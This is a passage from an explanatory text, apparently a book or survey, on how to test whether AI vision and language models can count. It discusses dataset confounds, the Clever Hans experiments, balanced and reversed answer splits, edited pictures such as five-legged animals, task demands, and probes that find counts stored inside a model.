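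To test extrapolation, the researchers had the models start counting from various numbers, so that training covered every number word up to 100 but never included more than 50 items. Four of the model types now scored between 46% and 84%. The fifth, which marks the positions of items by rotating their internal representations, scored 98.9%, but it failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. All these figures are the best of five training runs.

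### Limits of resources and missing rules

A system that has the rule for counting can still give a wrong answer on a large number because it lacks resources such as memory or time. Chang and Bisk write that learning to count means learning to count infinitely, but no person can do that. People lose their place in long counts, and counting to ten billion at one number a second would take more than 300 years. Similarly, a four-digit hand counter adds one at each click, even though it goes from 9999 back to 0000.

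Errors often show which of these is to blame:

| | Lack of resources | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where errors begin | Where memory, time or space runs out | At the edge of the training data |
| Typical wrong answers | Near misses, or off by a fixed amount | Familiar or round numbers, whatever the true count |
| What helps | Paper, more time, counting in groups | Training examples of the new size |

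Occasional slips also make accuracy fall gradually as the number of objects grows. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of miscounting each object is right about 99% of the time on 10 objects, 90% on 100 and 37% on 1,000. But a sudden collapse in accuracy does not prove that the rule is missing, because the hand counter fails suddenly too.

The Go-board model seems to have failed on pictures because it lacked the rule it needed. Its errors began exactly where its training pictures stopped, and it gave familiar answers such as 49 instead. A lack of resources is an unlikely explanation, since the model registered every stone and could write all the numbers up to 99. Pang and colleagues apply a similar test to Qwen3-VL. They treat errors that cluster at a fixed distance from the true number as a sign that the model has a working procedure with a fault, and widely scattered errors as a sign that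 it is estimating. Qwen3-VL was often wrong by exactly one in text, while its answers for pictures were scattered.

Commercial language models are harder to classify. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items were in a string, increasing the length one item at a time. They recorded the length up to which each model was right more often than not. The median was 50 items and the best result was 627.

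Some errors look like those of a system that is counting. In 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip. Beyond Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, as if it had dropped a hundred and otherwise counted correctly. But many other wrong answers were round numbers unrelated to the true count, which suggests guessing. Changing the separator between items from a comma to a section sign (§) also cut one model's limit from 89 to 19, although a rule for counting items should not depend on what separates them.

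Independent slips also cannot explain how quickly the models failed. Accuracy typically dropped from above 80% to below 20% as length increased by about one-tenth of the limit. If the chance of a slip were the same for each item, length would have to increase sevenfold to cause that drop.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made a typical model produce 224 times as much text, but the median change in the models' limits was zero. This would normally suggest that a lack of resources does not explain the limits. But they point out that notes are of little use when all the items look the same, because the model cannot tell which item a note refers to. A person would avoid this problem by ticking off each item with a pencil. Handing the string to another program might not help either, since the two models they tested could not copy more than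 a few hundred items without mistakes.

The most likely explanation is that some of these models have a procedure that works up to a certain size, and guess beyond it. The errors alone do not show whether that size depends on the training data or on the design of the network.

A fair test of extrapolation therefore uses numbers that are beyond the training data but well within the system's resources. The Go-board model can fairly be tested on 60 stones but not on 600, because the board has only 361 points. Choosing such numbers requires knowing what the training data contained, and companies rarely publish this for their commercial models. If a commercial model correctly counts 60 stones, it may have learned to count beyond its training range, or it may have trained on pictures of 60 stones.

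## Confounds in naturally occurring data

Even a tester who knows exactly what a system's training data contained can misread its correct answers, because the system may have produced them without counting. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse tested more than a century ago.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, believed he had taught his horse Hans to count, calculate and read. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, looked for trickery and correctly concluded that there was none.

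In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the horse's success. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not.

| What Hans had to do | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |
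| Count balls | Always right | Always wrong |

To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. To test counting, the questioner turned his back while someone pushed a few balls to one side. Hans tapped nine times for seven balls on one occasion and fourteen times on another.

Pfungst also fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he could not. Questioners were cueing him without noticing. They leaned forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. A questioner who knew this could get any answer by making these movements on purpose.

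A confound is something other than the tested capability that also produces right or wrong answers on the test. For the horse Hans, the confound was a movement of the questioner's head. In von Osten's demonstrations the questioner knew the answer, so the movement came at the right moment whether or not Hans could count. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have separated the two explanations. Pfungst separated them by changing what the questioner knew while keeping the question the same.

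Controlling a confound badly can be as misleading as ignoring it. Von Osten first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of the 108 trials that used them, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 trials, against 24% of the 25 trials in which he definitely could not see. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which would give a combined success rate of about 53% and suggest that Hans could often answer correctly without seeing anyone.

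### Confounds that lower a score

Some confounds raise a system's score by giving it a shortcut, as the questioner's movements did for the horse. Others make a system that can count look as if it cannot. For example, one sheep in a photograph may stand behind another, the answer key may list six sheep when the photograph shows seven, or the question may use a word the system has never encountered, such as "surcoats".

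A single accuracy figure mixes all of these together. To answer "How many sheep are lying down?", a system has to understand the question, find the right sheep and count them. Suppose 80% of the answers in a test are three or less. System A counts perfectly but understands only 90% of the questions and finds the right objects in only 89% of the pictures. If these failures are independent and A never answers correctly by luck, it scores about 80%. System B understands every question and finds every object but cannot count past three, and it also scores 80%. The two kinds of confound can cancel out, so the score does not give an upper or a lower limit on how often a system counted correctly.

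Nguyen, Huang and Hoai (2025), in *Can Current AI Models Count What We Mean, Not What They See?*, assembled PairTally, a set of 681 photographs that each show many objects of two kinds, such as black and white peppercorns. They asked ten models to count only one kind. GeCo is a specialised counting model that works from boxes drawn around three example objects, and its counts were off by an average of 50 objects. LLaMA-3.2, a general vision-language model, was off by an average of 55, so the two look about equally inaccurate by this measure.

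But GeCo's answer was too high for 85% of the photographs and LLaMA's for only 13%. For 60% of the photographs, GeCo's answer was closer to the total of both kinds than to the number requested. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the specialised models count well but do not follow the request, while the vision-language models are weak at counting itself. That may be too neat, because a model that counts all the peppercorns together may simply be unable to tell black ones from white ones. The comparison still separates two kinds of failure that the average error hides. (The vision-language models were medium-sized open ones, so the results don't tell us how well today's best models count.)

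### Where the confounds come from

Kuhnle defines dataset bias as systematic patterns that occur in a dataset by coincidence and are not characteristic of the task. Several of the many kinds he surveys affect counting.

Confounds can arise from how photographs are selected. People choose the angle, distance and lighting, and researchers then choose which photographs to collect. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to guess which of 12 object recognition datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for chance, although all 12 datasets were supposed to represent the same task. Photographers also like to fit their whole subject in the frame, so a counting test made from their pictures probably contains fewer half-hidden objects than a warehouse does.

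The people who write the questions and answers have habits too. Kuhnle describes evidence that paid online workers develop strategies for getting through the work, and that the wording of their instructions can steer them towards particular strategies. The workers who wrote questions for the first visual question answering dataset had to ask things that anyone could easily answer. Someone given those instructions and a photograph of a park is more likely to ask about the dogs than about the leaves.

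Simple cases also tend to dominate naturally occurring data. In the same dataset, a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "is" or "are" raises the overall score by more than 5 points, while answering every "why" and "where" question correctly would add only 4.1 points. A team that wants a higher score therefore has more reason to work on the easy questions. For counting, the easy and common cases are the small numbers.

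### Answering without looking

A system can sometimes answer correctly using only one of its inputs. Researchers check for this with a single-input baseline, a system that receives only the question or only the picture. Kuhnle reports that a question-only model answered almost half of the questions in the first visual question answering dataset correctly, including 78% of the yes-or-no questions. The first two or three words of a question were a strong clue to its answer. When researchers gave one model the picture and a blank question, it still got 44.3% right, and it got more than 50% right when they left in just the word "colour".

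The simplest baseline for counting questions always gives the most common answer. *Seeing past words* (Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues, 2020) lists the answers to the "How many" questions in Visual7W, another dataset of questions about photographs. In its training portion, the answer is one for 30% of these questions, two for 25%, three for 14% and zero for 9%. Only about 6% of the answers are above six. A program that always answers "one" is right on 30% of the questions. A program that used the wording of the question to choose between "one" and "two" could reach 55% without seeing a photograph, if it chose correctly every time the answer was one or two.

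Baselines that receive only part of the input are good for finding shortcuts in a dataset, but they are less informative about whether a particular model uses those shortcuts. If a system given only the question gets half the answers right, those answers can be found without the picture, but a model that also receives the picture may or may not find them that way. A dataset can contain shortcuts even when baseline scores are low, because some shortcuts need both inputs. For example, estimating the number of cups from the area they cover requires both the word "cups" and the picture.

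### Balanced pairs and changed answers

To repair the data, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced VQA 2.0, which pairs each question with two similar photographs that have different answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) reproduces one such pair for the question "What color is the fire hydrant?" VQA 2.0 is roughly twice the size of the original dataset, and every model tested did significantly worse on it.

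A question-only system has to give the same answer to both photographs in a pair, so it can get at most one of them right and score at most 50%. But it can still beat chance by guessing a common answer. Suppose the right answers for three pairs of photographs are one and two, two and three, and two and four. A system that always answers "two" gets half of them right, whereas a random guess between 0 and 20 would be right about 5% of the time. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) points out that knowing the usual answers from the training set still helps a model on the VQA 2.0 test. Giving credit only when both answers are right would remove this advantage, because a system that ignores the photograph would then score zero. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett used this stricter score for their counting component, but it was not the benchmark's main measure.

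*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* instead reorganised the existing questions into new training and test sets, called VQA-CP, so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between the two. For example, "two" might be the usual answer to "How many" questions in training, while another number is the usual answer in the test. A model that relies on the usual answers from training therefore gets more questions wrong, and the accuracy of existing models dropped significantly.

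This fixed the problem that VQA 2.0 had left, but it created a new shortcut. Researchers who know that the test reverses the training pattern can raise a model's score by making it avoid the common training answers, again without using the picture. This can also happen unintentionally. Dancette, Cadene and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Statistical Shortcuts for Open-ended Visual Counting*, note that work with such datasets often chose between models by their scores on the test set. That would favor any method that happened to suit that particular reversal, including methods that don't help a model use the picture.

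Each repair also dealt with only one pattern, the link between questions and answers. Training still reinforces any other clue that reduces errors, and some clues are part of the problem itself, such as the number of rules in SimpleLogic or the area that objects cover in a photograph.

### Two counting experiments from 2020

Changing the mix of answers is still a good way to find out what a model depends on. Two groups used it to study counting in 2020, with models that are long out of date.

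Parcalabescu and colleagues made three versions of the Visual7W counting questions. The standard version kept the natural mix of answers. The hard version included at most 200 examples of each answer, so that small numbers no longer dominated. In the interpolated version, all the training answers were even and all the test answers were odd.

They gave the standard and hard versions to LXMERT, a model that other researchers had already trained on VQA 2.0. Its accuracy fell from 53.9% on the standard version to 41.8% on the hard version. The table shows its accuracy for some individual answers.

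| Right answer | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| 3 | 32.8% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 17.1% |
| 6 | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| 7 | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 28.6% | 32.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed for most numbers. The overall score dropped by 12 points mainly because the hard version contains more of the questions LXMERT was already getting wrong.

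Counting twelve objects should be harder than counting seven, yet the table shows that LXMERT was about seven times as likely to be right when the answer was twelve as when it was seven. Parcalabescu and colleagues note that "12" or "a dozen" is a frequent answer in VQA 2.0. The model had apparently learned when twelve was a likely answer, and the dataset's balanced pairs had not prevented this.

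For the interpolated version they used another model, ViLBERT 12-in-1, and changed the task. Each photograph came with one true statement, such as "There are 4 magnets on the bottom of the fridge", and false ones with other numbers. After further training on each version, the model rated the true statement above a false one 83.3% of the time on the standard version, 77.5% on the hard version and 13.5% on the interpolated version. Some of the drop on the hard version may come from its much smaller training set. On the interpolated version, guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably learned that a statement with an odd number is never true, which held for every training example and failed for every test photograph. These scores are inflated, because the researchers checked each model 20 times during training on the same data and reported its best result.

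Dancette and colleagues ran a milder version of this experiment on TallyQA, a large set of counting questions. They removed 90% of the questions with even answers from the training set and 90% of those with odd answers from the test set. That left 87,289 odd and 13,707 even answers for training, so there were still plenty of examples of both. They tuned the models using only a held-out validation set with the same mix as the training set. The simple test questions require detecting one kind of object, while the complex ones add attributes or relations, such as counting only the giraffes that are sitting down.

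| Model | Familiar mix | Reversed mix, simple questions | Reversed mix, complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.8% | 13.1% | 29.0% |
| Picture only | 53.8% | 12.6% | 6.1% |
| Counter | 67.5% | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| RCN | 69.5% | 30.6% | 26.7% |
| SCN | 54.8% | 48.2% | 32.5% |

Counter is the model by Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, and RCN was the best model on TallyQA at the time. Both lost more than half their accuracy on the simple questions when the mix changed. On the complex questions, the system without access to the photographs did better than either.

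Dancette and colleagues designed SCN themselves. It gives each region of a picture a score between 0 and 1 for whether it contains a relevant object, adds up the scores and rounds the total. The other two treat each number as a separate label, with no built-in relation between "six" and "seven". SCN's 48.2% on the reversed mix is far from reliable counting, but it is the best result there by a wide margin. On the familiar mix, SCN scores only one point higher than a system that isn't given the picture, so someone choosing a model by held-out accuracy would have rejected it.

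It would be wrong to conclude that Counter and RCN never counted anything. When a picture is unclear, relying on the usual answer is sensible. Bayes' rule describes how to combine the two sources of information:

$P(n \mid \text{picture}) \propto P(\text{picture} \mid n)\,P(n)$

A well-trained model's answer depends on both the picture and how common each answer was in training. Suppose a blurred picture favours "two" over "one" by 4:1. If both answers are equally common in training, the model gives "two" a probability of 80%. Removing 90% of the twos from the training set cuts the odds to 0.4:1, so the probability of "two" falls to 29% and the model answers "one". If a clear picture favours "two" by 1,000:1, the same change leaves the odds at 100:1 and the model still answers "two". A model that counts well in clear pictures should therefore lose accuracy mainly on unclear ones. A large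 overall loss suggests that the model was unsure about most of the pictures.

### CountBench and its successors

*PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) reports two faults in TallyQA as a counting test for vision-language models: most of its answers are zero, one or two, and many of its labels are wrong because nobody had cleaned up the test set. For a better test, Beyer and colleagues turned to CountBench, a set of 540 web images whose captions mention a number of objects, with 60 images for each number from two to ten. Its makers had checked by hand that the captions, numbers and pictures agreed. Beyer and colleagues wrote a question for each image and called the result CountBenchQA.

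Always giving the same answer scores only 11% on CountBenchQA, compared with 30% on the Visual7W training questions. Beyer and colleagues' new model, PaliGemma, scored 81.9% on CountBenchQA and 81.7% on TallyQA's simple questions. Although these scores are almost the same, the CountBenchQA score is better evidence of counting because guessing common answers could contribute much less to it.

Some faults remain. Beyer and colleagues mention that several of the pictures for nine look extremely similar, with buttons or icons in a regular grid. A model could learn that this layout means nine without counting anything. One question is how many storeys a cottage has, and "two" is a good guess because the test has no answers below two. Some of the images have also disappeared from the web, and a widely available copy contains only 490 of the 540, so two published scores may be based on different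 sets of images. With 60 pictures for each number, Hoeffding's margin for accuracy on any one number is about 18 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues also note that some earlier counting datasets have few objects in each picture, while others have many objects that are nearly all of one kind. A model can do well on the second type by counting whatever fills the picture, regardless of the question. PairTally prevents this by putting two kinds of object in every photograph. But its photographs show mainly tabletops and household objects, and it leaves out pairs judged too hard to tell apart, such as light green and mint green cups. Leaving those out makes the test fairer, but it again means that someone has to judge which cases to include.

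### When the correlations are useful

An engineer might object that many of these patterns are facts about the world and that a good system should use them. Eggs come in dozens, so if a carton is partly hidden, "twelve" is the best answer anyone can give, and a test that penalizes it seems unreasonable.

Always giving the most common answer is good enough for some jobs. Suppose a shop has 100 cartons of eggs, 98 with twelve eggs and two with eleven. A system that always answers "twelve" is 98% accurate and puts the total at 1,200 instead of 1,198, which is close enough for ordering stock. But it will never find a carton with a missing egg, and its accuracy is not evidence that it can count eggs.

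A real pattern in the data can be dangerous to rely on if the user wants to know something slightly different from what it shows. Kuhnle recalls a medical model from the 1990s that learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them intensively. The model's predictions could be accurate as long as hospitals continued this treatment, but a hospital that used them to decide who needed intensive treatment would have sent these patients home.

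The same photographs can therefore be good data for an application and bad data for testing a capability. Kuhnle notes that some researchers regard equal numbers of each kind of object as a bias, because objects are not equally common in the world, while testers usually prefer equal numbers because they stop a system from succeeding by giving the most common answer. Each group is right for its own purpose. The shop should test its stock system on cartons as they arrive, nearly all of them full, but a test of counting needs about as many cartons of ten and eleven as of twelve.

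## Right and wrong answers that mislead about counting

Balancing the answers in a test removes the reward for always saying "two", but a system may still know the usual number for each kind of object. A model that recognises a dog can say that it has four legs without looking at them. The same is true of the wheels of a tricycle and the stripes of the Adidas logo, so the model could pass a balanced test without counting anything. Wrong answers can also mislead a tester, because a model may give one even though it has the information needed for the right answer.

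### Changing one number in a picture

Counterfactual pairs can separate counting from recall. A tester can show a model a picture of a dog with four legs and a picture of the same dog with five. A system that only recalls the usual number answers "four" both times and gets the second picture wrong. The balanced pairs in VQA 2.0 work in a similar way, but each pair consists of two different photographs, so if a model fails on one, the cause could be the background or the lighting instead of the number.

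*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures. For each pair, an image generator produced a realistic picture of a familiar subject, then changed how many of one part it had, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. The researchers checked every pair by hand and regenerated the faulty ones. They kept most of the numbers small because models count small numbers best, so a wrong answer is less likely to result from the counting being too hard.

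They gave 16 vision-language models a four-option multiple-choice question about each picture. On average, the models were right on 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, it would have made up about 33%. The usual number still made up about 74% of the errors when the models had to write their own answer, so the options don't explain the pattern.

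An ordinary miscount could also produce the usual number, since many of the edits are small. But a model that tended to overlook parts would count too low whether the edit had added or removed a part. Instead, when a part was missing, the models gave the usual number, which was now too high, for about 65% of the pictures. When the edit had added parts, they gave the usual number, now too low, for 22% to 36%. This pattern is better evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy alone.

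Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the edited ones, where Google's open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6%. Someone choosing a model for counting by its score on ordinary pictures would have picked Sonnet 5.

The picture seems to prompt the model to give the usual number. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing words such as "parrot" in the questions with "animal" made almost no difference. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on the edited pictures rose by 4.3 points. They note that blurring cannot fully hide the subject, because the shape of a leg or a feather often reveals it.

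Models did much worse in an earlier experiment. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models of the time to count the legs in pictures of 23 birds edited to have three legs and 68 mammals edited to have five. The models were right 2.12% of the time and gave the animal's usual number of legs 94% of the time. All five had answered every counting question correctly on unedited pictures of familiar subjects. Without the edited pictures, that perfect score would have looked like strong evidence that they could count.

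### Reasoning, tools and pointing

For the main *CounterCount* results, Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning and limited each answer to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they switched reasoning on for four open models, two small and two larger, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens, average accuracy on the edited pictures rose by 3.8 points for multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points for written answers. They did not report this comparison for the two closed models in the study, Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results don't show how well those models count when they can reason first.

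Vo and colleagues tested reasoning models, a model with image tools, and models trained to point at objects. The table shows how often each gave the right number of legs for the edited animals.

| Who or what answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original five models, average | 2.1% |
| Grok-4 | 2.6% |
| o4-mini with tools for cropping and zooming | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% |
| Molmo-72B, which can point at objects | 48.9% |
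| Moondream-2B, pointing at every object | 74.4% |
| People who saw the picture for 2 seconds | 93.8% |

The tools made little difference partly because o4-mini used them for only about 40% of the leg questions. Even when it used them, it was right only 8% of the time. On the full benchmark, which also includes flags, logos and game boards, it was right 52% of the time when it used tools. But the model chose when to use them, so these figures don't show how accurate it would be if it always used them.

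Moondream-2B has about two billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading models. Its counting function returns a location for each object it finds, and the researchers counted these locations to get its answer. This is close to the rule of numbering each object once, and a model that works this way cannot simply state the usual number. It still has to find the objects correctly, and it got 0% on a task with patterns of small shapes in a grid. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table does not show what newer ones can do with reasoning and tools.

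Hints meant to help a model count can also give it a new shortcut. Without hints, GPT-4.1 gave the correct number of legs in 9.5% of cases. Vo and colleagues then showed it a four-legged animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labeled, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy rose to 60.8%. But every edited mammal in the test had five legs, so the model could have guessed "five" from the hints. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that it had started to count.

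### When a system knows more than it shows

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes a basic distinction that psychologists have long used to interpret failures by children and animals and applies it to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work in linguistics. For example, a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

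Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. They may know nothing about gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. To find out which, psychologists used a test that did not require babies to hold anything. The babies saw objects resting on a surface and objects that appeared to float, and they looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. This suggested that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

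Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot make the sounds of English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability for language.

He suggests three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by passing its images through a model of the eye. They can give people the machine's limits, for example by making them choose from the same short list of labels. Or they can adapt the task to each, as animal researchers do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers.

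Psychologists call this kind of obstacle a task demand, a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. Turning the sum into a story adds a task demand, because the test-taker also has to understand the story.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect on 13 open language models. In one experiment they tested whether models could tell "Rachelle had bought that chair" from the ungrammatical "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They did this in two ways:

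- They asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and had it answer 1 or 2.
- They calculated the probability that the model gave to each sentence, and counted it as right if the grammatical one was more probable.

Models generally scored higher when the researchers compared the probabilities than when the models had to answer the question, where some did little better than guessing. Across four kinds of task, models scored lower on the more demanding test, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. For one model, the less demanding tests also detected abilities earlier in training. These models are now old, but the result shows that two tests of the same ability can give different results because of how the model has to answer.

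A test of another ability can also require counting. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses puzzles in which a model has to continue a pattern of letters by analogy. Some researchers argue that certain versions require counting, so a model that counts badly will fail them even if it is good at analogies. The paper also describes a comparison of people and models on grammar in which the people received more context, which made their task easier.

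### Counting cats in a passage

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gives the most detailed case of a model that answers wrongly although the right number can be found inside it. Each prompt consists of a short passage and a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Garcia combined 6 numbers of cats, 3 levels of distraction by other animals, 4 passage lengths and 3 spacings in every possible way, which gave 216 combinations. With 20 passages for each, he had 4,320 prompts. This factorial design stops the number of cats from always rising with the length of the passage, for example, so a model can't easily substitute one for the other, and a researcher can't easily measure one while meaning to measure the other.

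He then trained probes, the kind of simple calculation that Pang and colleagues used to find stones on their Go boards. Garcia's probes predict the count as a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers:

$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$

Here h is the list of internal numbers at one stage of processing, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the best probe had an R² of 0.997, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average. When Garcia shuffled the right answers before training, R² fell to about zero, so the probes were not just memorising examples.

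In a later test with one to nine items, he limited the model's answers to a digit from 1 to 9. The model was right 13.7% of the time, barely above the 11% it would get by guessing. Rounding a probe's prediction to the nearest whole number gave the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Garcia's explanation is geometrical. At the end of its processing, the model calculates a score for each possible next token, such as the digit "7". The score comes from multiplying the internal numbers h by a row of stored numbers for that token, r₇, and adding up the results. Suppose that having more cats in the passage shifts h by some amount a in the direction d. The score for "7" then becomes

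$r_7 \cdot (h + a\,d) = r_7 \cdot h + a\,(r_7 \cdot d)$

If r₇ and d are at right angles, the last term is zero, and the number of cats has no direct effect on the score for "7". Garcia found that his probes' directions were almost at right angles to the digits' rows, with a cosine of at most 0.032 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). Two random directions in such a large space are also nearly at right angles, so the model seems to have no particular link between the probes' directions and the digits' rows.

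To test the explanation, he retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 of the model's roughly eight billion parameters. The table shows accuracy when the model could answer only with those digits.

| Task | Original model | After retraining the digit rows | Probe, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting items in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Counting a letter | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
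| Adding | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Finding the length of a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

With the repair, the model had 0% accuracy at counting items when it could write freely. Garcia therefore tried a larger change to the layers that control attention, with 7.67 million trainable parameters. After this change, the model averaged 83.1% accuracy in free writing on a mixture of counting and addition.

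He concludes that the model represents the count internally but cannot output it. The probes and the nine-row repair support this for single-digit answers, but some of his other results suggest that geometry is only part of the explanation. When he retrained a different set of layers, accuracy rose to 96%, although the right digit still ranked about 3,400th when he applied the final scoring step to the model's internal numbers. The retraining therefore improved counting without producing the better alignment that his explanation requires. All of these repairs used counting examples, so some of the improvement may be new learning.

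The model's accuracy also depended heavily on how it had to answer, and much of its apparent inability to count was a failure to give a bare digit straight away. In chat format, its first token was the right digit only 22% of the time, because it usually began with a marker that opens its reasoning. When it could finish, it was right 91% of the time. It also got 88.7% on passages in more natural language. In free writing on the original kind of passage, its accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt format and the token limit.

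### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that a model's internal numbers contain certain information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. It does not show that the model knows the answer. A photograph of a dog also contains information about how many legs the dog has, and a good enough program could work out the number from the pixels, but the photograph cannot count. Researchers use simple probes so that the probe itself computes as little of the answer as possible.

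Garcia gave his main probe the average of the model's internal numbers at the places where the counted words appear, so he had already located those words for it. But another probe used only the numbers at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, and it gave the right count 96% of the time. Locating the words in advance therefore cannot explain most of the main probe's success.

A probe may also detect something that accompanies the count. Vo and colleagues trained one on the part of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, that processes images. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy, while the full model got 49.71%, about chance. They conclude that the language part of the model overrides what the image part has detected. But an image generator had added the fifth legs, so the probe might have detected traces of the editing instead of the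 number of legs.

They also ran the experiment with four or five plain rectangles drawn by a program, which leaves no such traces. The probe was right 99.42% of the time and the model 65.52%. This makes it more plausible that the image part registers the number. Rectangles have no usual number, yet the model was still wrong about a third of the time, so prior knowledge cannot be the only reason for its errors on the animals.

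To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. Pang and colleagues did this by hiding stones from their model. Alzahrani and colleagues increased models' attention to the parts they had to count, using boxes people had drawn around those parts. Accuracy on edited pictures rose by 3.3 points on average. Some of the unused information was therefore usable, but the gain was small compared with the 42-point gap in accuracy between ordinary and edited pictures, especially as Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

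### How much one answer tells a tester

An answer is useful evidence only if a system that can count and a system that cannot would be likely to answer differently. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model counts legs or recalls the usual number. On ordinary pictures, a model that counts is right 98% of the time and one that recalls is right 92% of the time. After one right answer, the probability that the model counts is

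$\dfrac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.92} \approx 0.52$

so the tester has learned almost nothing. On edited pictures, suppose a model that counts is right 97% of the time and one that recalls is right 10% of the time. A single right answer now raises the probability to about 91%.

Wrong answers can be just as uninformative. If the test cuts the model off before it finishes its reasoning, a model that can count may be wrong 90% of the time, the same as one that cannot. The probability then stays at 50% after a wrong answer. A tester has to check for different things depending on the result:

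| Result | Another possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model recalled the usual number | Change the number and keep the rest of the picture |
| Right answer | The model guessed | Use many pairs and require both answers to be right |
| Wrong answer | The model misunderstood the question | Reword it without hinting at the answer |
| Wrong answer | The model had no room to work | Let it reason and finish its answer |
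| Wrong answer | The model could not make out the objects | Use larger and clearer objects |

A defender of a model could keep explaining away failures by naming one task demand after another. Such an excuse is worth taking seriously only if it predicts that the model will do better once the tester removes the demand. Garcia's model did much better when it could finish its answer, so the excuse was a good one there. If a model still miscounts large, clear objects after plenty of time to reason, the tester has good reason to conclude that it cannot count them, much as researchers concluded that Nim could not use grammar.

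### Are edited pictures a fair test?

A test with five-legged dogs can be relevant to normal use even though such dogs hardly exist, because unusual numbers matter in practice, as with the carton that is missing an egg. In *CounterCount*, models overlooked missing parts more often than any other change. The edited pictures were also clear enough for people, who were almost as accurate on them as on the ordinary ones.

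Alzahrani and colleagues used artificial pictures because two photographs that differ only in the number of one part are extremely difficult to find. But their test covers only cases where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. A model that fails on a five-legged dog might still count scattered buttons correctly, so a tester also needs pictures of ordinary objects that have no usual number.

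The edited parts in *CounterCount* are fully visible, so models don't need to rely on the usual number, as they reasonably might when part of an object is hidden. A model might still take "How many legs does this animal have?" as a question about dogs in general. *CounterCount* tested this by telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on the edited pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the errors. People scored 97.5% without this instruction and 97.8% with it.

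People fall back on the usual number when they have too little time to look. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, people who saw an edited animal for 0.2 seconds gave the right number 50% of the time and the usual number 34% of the time. With 2 seconds, 94% of their answers were right. Limiting the viewing time follows Firestone's advice to give people some of a machine's limits, since a model that answers without reasoning might be more like a person who has only had a glimpse. The five original models still did far worse than people did after 0.2 seconds.

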